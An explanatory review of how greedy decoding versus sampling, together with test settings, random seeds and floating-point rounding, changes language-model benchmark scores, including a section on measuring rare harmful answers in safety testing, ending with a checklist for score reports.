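The clearest reversal is between the two 1.5-billion-parameter models in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Qwen2.5-Math and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model that DeepSeek made from it. The paper gives the difference between greedy and sampled averages as at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math and 12 to 18 points for the distilled model, but a few results fall outside these ranges. Greedy decoding led by 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math before reinforcement learning, and it trailed by 10.5 points for the distilled model trained on the full set of problems.

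The distilled model could use up to 12,288 tokens for greedy answers and 32,768 for sampled ones. Some of its deficit under greedy decoding may therefore come from sound chains of thought that hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

The gap between greedy and sampled scores depends on more than how often a model loops, because a loop lowers accuracy only on a problem the model would otherwise have solved. Before reinforcement learning, 22.5% of the distilled model's greedy answers to the training problems ended in a loop, as did 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's. But on one set of these problems, the distilled model solved almost half of its sampled attempts and Qwen2.5-Math about a third, so loops could lower the distilled model's score more.

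It also lost a larger share of its accuracy with greedy decoding on harder tests. Before reinforcement learning, its greedy score was 81% of its sampled score on MATH-500 and 50% of it on AIME 2024.

Larger distilled models also do worse with greedy decoding. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the 32-billion-parameter version solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with greedy decoding, 21 at temperature 0.7, and 24 at temperature 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.8. The scores of three Qwen3 base models changed by at most two problems between greedy decoding and temperature 0.7, some rising and some falling, and differences that small are not meaningful on a 30-problem test.

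Compression can cause a similar problem. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reduces the weights of Qwen3-32B to 2 bits each. The compressed model scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at temperature 0.6, and the share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. Qwen3-8B, compressed the same way, scored 16% to 17% with either decoder, and nearly all of its answers looped or hit the length limit. Sampling can help a weakened model that still solves most problems, but not one that has lost the ability to solve them.

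Greedy decoding can also make such models use more tokens. The compressed Qwen3-32B wrote 10,248 tokens per answer with greedy decoding and 7,325 at temperature 0.6. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which tests models on writing programs that build 3D objects, reports that Google's small Gemini Flash Lite model used about 63,000 thinking tokens per answer at temperature 0, roughly 16 times the 4,000 or so it used at 0.7. The larger Gemini Pro model performed about equally well at every temperature from 0 to 1.5.

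### Reasoning models that tolerate greedy decoding

A distilled model can score about as well with greedy decoding as with sampling. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill on ProsQA, a planning task that requires following links between made-up categories. It scored 95.0% with greedy decoding and 97.2% at temperature 0.6, a difference of little more than one problem out of 60. Chains averaged about the same length under both decoders, so few of the greedy chains can have run on endlessly.

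What seems to be the same model does much worse on competition mathematics with greedy decoding than with sampling. In *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding*, Su, Zhang and He (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME 2025. It scored 23.3% with greedy decoding and averaged 32.5% over eight samples. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are ordinary instruction-tuned models, the average greedy and sampled scores over six benchmarks differed by less than half a point.

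Greedy decoding usually scores higher than sampling on questions about images. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling on three models and three benchmarks. In 24 of 27 settings, greedy decoding beat the best sampler by more than the standard deviation between seeds. They tuned each sampler on the same questions they used for the final scores, which favours sampling, so the true advantage of greedy decoding may be slightly larger.

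Greedy decoding's advantage nearly disappears for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, it scored 54.1% with greedy decoding and 53.2% with the developers' recommended sampling settings.

The table orders the comparisons by the greedy–sampled gap.

| Model | Task | Greedy | Sampled | Gap (points) | Sampling | Source |
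|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HumanEval | 58.5% | 31.8% | +26.7 | Temperature 1.0, 128 answers | Song and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | Nested expressions | 35.7% | 13.9% | +21.8 | Temperature 1.0, 5 answers | *The Communication Bottleneck* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 54.0% | 39.7% | +14.3 | Temperature 1.0, 3 answers | La Rosa |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 83.5% | 72.0% | +11.5 | Temperature 1.0, 128 answers | Song and colleagues |
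| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 66.7% | 60.0% | +6.7 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, 3 answers | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU | 52.6% | 47.8% | +4.8 | Temperature 0.7, 4 answers | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, further trained | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.8% | 40.1% | +1.7 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, 4 answers | *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* |
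| Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B | MMMU | 54.1% | 53.2% | +0.9 | Recommended settings, 4 answers | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 84.5% | 83.8% | +0.7 | Temperature 1.0, 128 answers | Song and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further trained | MATH | 47.2% | 46.8% | +0.4 | Temperature 0.8, 4 answers | *Entropy Regularization* |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Six reasoning benchmarks | 49.4% | 49.2% | +0.2 | Temperature 0.7, 3 answers | Su and colleagues |
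| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | ProsQA | 95.0% | 97.2% | −2.2 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, 3 answers | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 32.5% | −9.2 | 8 answers | Su and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, further trained | Six mathematics benchmarks | 46.1% | 56.6% | −10.5 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, 4 answers | *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* |

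### What separates the cases

Sampling temperature explains much of greedy decoding's lead in the upper part of the table. All four of its leads above 10 points are over sampling at temperature 1, while its leads at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8 are below 7 points. GPT-4-Turbo barely lost accuracy on GSM8K even at temperature 1, so a high temperature hurts accuracy only if the model assigns enough probability to bad tokens.

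In the table, only models that write long chains score clearly lower with greedy decoding than with sampling. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, though. In the earlier comparison of soft decoders, QwQ-32B scored about the same with both methods, while the distilled DeepSeek model of the same size scored much lower with greedy decoding. Both write long chains, but the distilled model learned them by imitation. The contrast between Qwen2.5-Math and the model that DeepSeek made from it also suggests that distillation matters, although distillation lengthened the chains too, so we can't separate the two effects in that pair.

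Difficulty also affects the gap between greedy and sampled scores. With greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model lost about 2 points on ProsQA, where it solves nearly everything, and about 9 on AIME 2025. These gaps are rough estimates because ProsQA had only 60 problems and AIME 30, but they are consistent with the higher looping rates on hard problems described earlier.

The format of the answer affects the gap even without a chain of thought. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and is well calibrated, meaning that each answer is right as often as its probability suggests. Greedy decoding is then right 70% of the time, and sampling is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Chen and colleagues prove more generally that greedy decoding is best if the model is well calibrated and much more confident in its top answer than in the others.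 About 89% of the answers in VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, are a single token, so for these the greedy token is also the most probable answer.

Greedy decoding doesn't always score higher on multiple-choice questions. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the chain usually determines the answer, so sampling the final token adds little risk. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options, Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B scored 46.0% with greedy decoding and 53.0% with sampling. The average across benchmarks doesn't show this, because the model scored higher with greedy decoding on other benchmarks.

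A tester can also use different decoders for the chain and the answer, as Butt and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues sampled the chain from Qwen3-VL-Thinking and decoded the answer greedily. This scored higher than sampling both in 17 of 18 settings, by up to 2.9 points. It did not always beat fully greedy decoding, which scored 81.5% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, compared with 81.1% when the chain was sampled with temperature alone. Chen and colleagues emphasise a rise from 54.1% to 60.9% on MMMU, but that result used beam search for the chain, and using beam search for both the chain and the answer reached 59.8%.

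### Recommended and fixed settings

Developers of reasoning models generally recommend sampling, usually at a temperature between 0.6 and 1. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's models recommend it to avoid loops and to let the model explore other lines of reasoning.

Direct evidence supports sampling as a way to avoid loops. When *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) switched from greedy decoding to DeepSeek-R1's recommended temperature of 0.6, repetition fell and accuracy rose, both for its own model and for the base model. Exploration is a weaker reason to sample when a user wants only one answer, because a sampled chain may find a better approach than the greedy chain but may equally abandon a good one.

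DeepSeek recommends temperatures from 0.5 to 0.7 for R1, and *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives 0.6 as the suggested default. *AIDABench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, lists the settings developers recommended for newer models in early 2026. *Soohak* (2026), a research-level mathematics benchmark, lists settings for the GPT and Gemini families.

| Model | Recommended setting | Listed in |
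|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Temperature 0.6 | *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without thinking | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 | *AIDABench* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | Ignores sampling settings | *AIDABench* |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20 | *AIDABench* |
| Qwen3-Max, without thinking | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | *AIDABench* |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Temperature 1.0 | *AIDABench* |
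| Gemini 3 Pro | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 40 | *AIDABench* |
| GPT and GPT-OSS, reasoning | Temperature 1.0 | *Soohak* |

Several newer models thus have a recommended temperature of 1, higher than R1's. Qwen may also be moving to 1, since *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) lists temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 as the recommended settings for the Qwen thinking model it tests. Reinforcement learning on rollouts sampled at temperature 1 could explain the change, because it can make a model reliable at that temperature. According to *3DCodeBench*, Google even warns Gemini 3 users against temperatures below 1. Flash Lite's 63,000 tokens at temperature 0 are consistent with that warning, although it had no such problem at 0.7.

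The developers of RoboBrain, a model for controlling robots, recommend greedy decoding rather than sampling, and *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* uses greedy decoding for that model's main result. Mistral suggests a temperature of 0.15, which is close to greedy decoding, for some instruction-tuned models.

Default temperatures can also differ from those that testers describe as recommended. La Rosa checked several defaults in July 2026 and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's API documentation both listed 1.0. *Soohak* lists 0.6 as the recommended temperature for Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking.

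Some models do not let users choose greedy decoding. OpenAI's o1 models had no temperature setting, so *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) averages their accuracy over 20 sampled answers per problem and reports this sampled accuracy in the column for greedy accuracy.

DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode ignores the user's sampling settings and uses its own defaults, so a tester who asks for temperature 0 may report a sampled score as a greedy one without noticing. Anthropic's interface rejects a random seed when Claude's adaptive thinking is on, so *3DCodeBench* reports single runs for Claude, while it repeats the Gemini tests with three seeds.

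## How the choice of decoding changes benchmark conclusions

Readers use benchmark scores to rank models and to judge whether a training method works. The decoding method is one of several test settings that can change a score, and on small benchmarks the change can be as large as the gain reported for a new training method.

### How far test settings move a score

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) audited the mathematics scores of open reasoning models, which their developers had tested in very different ways. DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers per problem, sampled at temperature 0.6, while the developers of Oat-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, used a single greedy answer of at most 3,000 tokens. The auditors ran nine models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a competition set of 40 problems, and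 varied the test settings.

Changing only the random seed moved AIME scores by up to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe this as a standard deviation, but a score on 30 independently answered problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and most of the values they later list for AIME 2024 are between 3 and 8 points. The 15 points are more likely the difference between the best and worst of 20 runs.

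Temperature mattered about as much, with average accuracy varying by up to 15 points between temperatures of 0 and 1. The best scores came at higher temperatures, which fits the earlier finding that distilled models loop under greedy decoding. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise testers to find the best temperature for each model. Testers should do this on separate problems, because the best of eleven temperatures on the test itself may score highest partly by chance.

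In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) kept temperature and top-p at the recommended values and varied other settings. They tested four distilled DeepSeek models, usually with 64 answers per problem. Repeating an identical test changed the scores by at most 1.4 points, so larger differences probably come from the settings.

| Setting varied | Change in score | Benchmark | Source |
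|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Up to 15 points | AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature, 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points | Three mathematics sets | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points | Three mathematics sets | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points | AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Testing software | 0 and 4.5 points for two models | AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
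| Order of answer options | Mostly above 5 points | GPQA-Diamond | Sun and colleagues |
| Version of the problem set | Up to 3.9 points | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Sun and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the problem | Under 2 points | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Sun and colleagues |

Versions of the AIME differ in how they describe the figures in some problems, and models usually scored higher with complete descriptions. On GPQA-Diamond, models did best when the correct answer was always placed at option A, a placement that is the default in some testing software.

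Sun and colleagues also show that averaging many answers can fail to reduce sampling noise. They fixed the random seed and drew 16 answers to each problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding answers after the first did not change the average score in 37 of 48 combinations of seed and benchmark, presumably because the same seed kept producing the same text. A report can therefore accurately cite 16 answers per problem when the average has as much sampling noise as a single run.

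### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models with the same procedure, averaging ten runs on each AIME and three on MATH-500. The table shows some of the scores before and after each model's developers added their training. OpenThinker learned by imitation and the others by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
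|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% → 28.9% | 22.3% → 21.3% | 84.9% → 85.1% |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% → 36.3% | 22.3% → 27.0% | 84.9% → 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% | 84.9% → 87.8% |
| Light-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 52.3% → 53.0% | 39.0% → 41.0% | 94.1% → 93.5% |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% | 64.3% → 79.4% |
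| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3% → 30.5% | 7.3% → 26.0% | 77.1% → 88.3% |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these gains disappeared. Among the reinforcement-learning versions of the distilled 1.5B model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains only in DeepScaleR. Reinforcement learning clearly improved base models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but usually by less than Qwen's own instruction tuning did. Models trained to imitate reasoning chains kept their gains on the newer AIME.

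The audit is slightly too harsh on some methods. Its opening chart compares their ten-run average scores with the spread of single runs of the starting model, but a ten-run average varies much less than a single run. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on AIME 2025, where single runs had standard deviations of 5.2 points before training and 3.7 after it. With those deviations, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2.0 points, so run-to-run randomness would seldom produce a gain that large. Hochlehnert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that FastCuRL's gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems.

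The results also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. DeepScaleR's training raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 by 9.0 points but pass@10 by only 0.2. S1.1-7B, which learned by imitation, gained 5.7 points in pass@1 and 13.5 in pass@10. DeepScaleR therefore ranks first by gain for users who want one answer, while S1.1-7B ranks first for those who can check ten.

### What repeated sampling averages out

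Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth about 3.3 percentage points. If a model solves half of them, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 32% to 68%.

This error has two sources, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate with a standard formula. Let N be the number of problems, R the number of answers per problem, and p a problem's success rate. The variance of the score is

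(1/N) × (B + W/R),

where B is the variance of p between problems and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a problem. Drawing more answers reduces only W/R. Adding problems reduces both parts.

Suppose a model never solves 10 of the 30 problems, always solves another 10, and solves the remaining 10 half the time. Then B is 0.167 and W is 0.083. If the tester cares only about these 30 problems, differences between the problems are not an error, and only W/R counts. If the score is meant to predict performance on new problems of the same kind, B counts as well.

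| Answers per problem | Standard error, these 30 problems | Standard error, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 4 | 2.6 points | 7.9 points |
| 16 | 1.3 points | 7.6 points |
| 64 | 0.7 points | 7.5 points |

With greedy decoding, each problem's success rate is either 0 or 1, so W is zero and, in theory, repeated runs give the same score. But if the model solves half the problems, B rises to 0.25, and the standard error for new problems is again 9.1 points. A greedy score is therefore as uncertain an estimate of accuracy on new problems as a single sampled run with the same accuracy, and a less precise one than an average of 16 samples.

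Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, sampling five answers per problem at temperature 0.3. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited answers per problem would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repeated sampling would help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

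They also warn against treating all 495 answers from a model as independent. The resulting interval is about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

Sampling several answers per problem is much more useful for comparing models. For example, a second model might have the same success rate as the first on each of the 30 problems. If the two models were tested on different sets of problems, with one answer per problem, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 12.9 points. Testing them on the same set would reduce this to 7.5 points, because a hard problem would lower both scores and B would cancel out. With 16 answers per problem on the same set, the standard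 error would be 1.9 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that real models come fairly close to this ideal, because models with similar overall accuracy tend to fail on the same problems. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a typical comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance if the tester ignores the pairing. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging to between 2 and 4.

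Wang also compared sampling temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. The total noise in the difference between two models was similar at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8, most of the noise came from random variation in a model's answers to the same problem, which averaging can remove, while at 0.2 most of it came from differences between problems. The lower temperature made repeated runs agree more closely, but it didn't make a comparison based on single runs more reliable.

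In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) calculates how many runs it takes to detect a small gain. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a true gain of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 16 runs of each model. A gain of 3 points takes 44 runs and a gain of 2 points takes 99, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed.

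### A gain that became a loss

In Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics that updated all the weights raised Qwen3-14B's greedy score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 26.7%. The result reversed when Verma repeated the test in thinking mode, in which Qwen3 writes a long chain of thought before its answer. The original model averaged 45.8% over four seeds, and the trained model averaged 22.2% over three.

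Thinking mode and the decoder changed together, so the reversal cannot be attributed to decoding alone. The book nevertheless presents it as a lesson about decoding mode, and one caption describes it as greedy against sampled decoding. Separating the two effects would require testing greedy decoding with thinking on and sampling with thinking off.

Thinking mode seems the more likely cause, because the trained model scored about the same in both tests, while the original model scored almost 36 points higher with thinking on. Verma concludes that updating all the weights damaged the model's ability to use thinking mode. A version trained through small added matrices, with the original weights frozen, scored 46.7% in thinking mode, which supports this explanation.

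The greedy gain is also weak evidence by itself, because it is only five more problems out of 30. Even if the trained model solved every problem the original did plus five more, two equally good models that differ on five problems would differ in the same direction on all five in one case out of 16.

Token limits can also distort a comparison between modes. In another of Verma's tests, with thinking on, a 512-token limit cut off the reasoning before the answer and made a trained model look broken. With thinking off, a 2,048-token limit and stricter answer extraction, the same model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, compared with 89.5% for the original model.

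### Why greedy scores differ between machines

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change its value. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that distance, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds either number to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding the other number leaves it at 1.

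A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums into pieces and adds the pieces together. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the model, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. On a public service, other users' requests can therefore affect the answer to an identical question. Even a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the leading token had a probability of 46.65% and the runner-up 46.64%, and a run on a different configuration ranked the runner-up first.

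Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations. FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 1.0 points |
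| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 0.9 points |

The distilled Qwen model's standard deviation of 9.2 points is about what one would get by tossing a coin to decide whether the answer to each problem was correct on each configuration. Sampled runs of the same model varied less in the audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. So a greedy score from one machine can depend on chance as much as a single sampled score does, and repeating the test on that machine may not reveal this.

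Changing only the number format can change the text that greedy decoding produces. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models with greedy decoding on identical hardware in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. Each format gave the same text every time, but the two formats gave different texts for 49% to 100% of prompts. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the median gap between the two highest logits was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in texts that stayed the same.

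On HumanEval, the two formats produced identical text from Qwen2.5-3B for only 26% of problems, but on 98% of problems both programs passed or both failed. On GSM8K, though, 19% of the model's answers changed between right and wrong. If such changes are equally likely in both directions, they largely cancel out on a large benchmark. A 19% rate would move a score by about 1.2 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and by about 8 points on a set of 30.

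Averages over many samples should be less sensitive to rounding, because a tiny change in two tokens' probabilities barely affects how often sampling picks each one. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that splitting a model across two GPUs instead of one moved averages of 64 answers by less than 2 points. The differences of up to 8 points between computing clusters in the other audit look harder to explain, though chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages.

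Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs where the budget allows and FP32 for greedy tests. To save memory, their software stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Du and colleagues recompute only the last layer in FP32, and only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Their method raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU and slowed generation by less than 4%, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more.

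### What one greedy answer hides

A greedy test cannot show how often a model would give a different answer when sampled. This matters most for safety, because a rare harmful answer will eventually occur if enough people use the model. If sampling produces a harmful answer to one in a million requests of some kind, a service that receives a million such requests a day would produce about one harmful answer daily.

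Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic tests systematically underestimate such risks. Their safety comparison combines repeated sampling with changes to the prompt, so it does not isolate the effect of the decoder. They also claim that greedy decoding hides abilities that emerge suddenly in larger models. The opposite happened on the parity task, where greedy accuracy jumped while sampled accuracy rose smoothly.

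In their broader case against deterministic software, they also confuse making answers repeatable with limiting the model to one answer per question. Software that fixes the order of additions makes greedy answers repeatable, but it can do the same for sampled answers if the tester records the random seeds. A developer can therefore study the whole range of answers and still reproduce each one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts fixed. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, and an automatic judge marked each answer as harmful or not. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

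| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers changed along with the decoder here, and that number probably explains most of the difference. If a request has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, one is very unlikely to appear in a single sample but almost certain to appear in 10,000. The judge's mistakes also add up over that many answers. If it wrongly marked one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag 63% of requests by mistake. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's errors are rarer than that, at least for this model.

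*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares the decoders more directly, using prompts to which a model gave a harmless greedy answer without refusing. Even at temperature 2, only 0.72% to 1.40% of sampled answers to these prompts were harmful, so for most of them the greedy answer was a good guide to a single sampled answer. The figures leave out prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, where a sampled answer might comply.

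*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences may explain the switches at temperature 0. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that safety failures became more common as temperature rose but still occurred at low temperatures. Greedy decoding thus reduces variation in a model's safety behaviour, but a single greedy test can still miss a failure that would occur on another machine.

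A tester needs about 3,000 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from a version of the model that they altered to behave badly. They then use importance ratios, as in the training updates described earlier, to estimate how often the original model gives harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

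### When a greedy test is the better choice

Greedy tests suit large benchmarks, where one answer per problem is often the best use of a budget. In the earlier example, generating 16 answers to each of 30 problems gives 480 answers and a standard error of 7.6 points when estimating accuracy on new problems. With one answer to each of 480 such problems, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, for their programming benchmark, repetition is worthwhile only when obtaining a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer. Competition problems are scarce, which is a good reason to sample repeatedly on the AIME.

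Developers also need repeatable outputs for debugging. If a software update isn't meant to change the model, they can compare greedy answers from before and after the update and start looking for the bug at the first token that differs. Joshi and colleagues accept this use of determinism, along with its use in regression tests and some audits. The hardware, batch size and number format have to stay fixed, or rounding may cause the difference.

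Older papers often report only greedy scores, so a new greedy score can be compared with them more closely than a sampled score can. Greedy accuracy is also the right measure for a product that will use greedy decoding. If the product will sample, a developer can use greedy tests during development, since they take little compute, and measure sampled accuracy before release.

### What a score report should state

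A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how much of a difference could be chance:

- **Decoding:** the temperature, top-p and top-k for the chain of thought and for the final answer, and the settings that the service applied if it overrides the user's choice.
- **Reasoning:** whether thinking mode was on, the token limit, and the share of answers that reached it.
- **Problems and scoring:** the version of the benchmark, the prompt, the order of any answer options, and the method of extracting answers.
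- **Repetition:** the number of problems, the number of answers to each, and whether every answer had its own seed.
- **Uncertainty:** the standard error for the fixed set of problems and for new problems of the same kind.
- **Computing:** the software version, number format, type and number of GPUs, and batch size.

Researchers who claim that training improved a model should test it before and after training with the same script, and report the difference in score on each problem. They should measure and report the gap between greedy and sampled scores the same way, because both scores come from the same problems. For the invented model above, a report might read: "50.0% on 30 problems, with 16 independently sampled answers to each at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The standard error is 1.3 points for these problems and 7.6 points for new ones."
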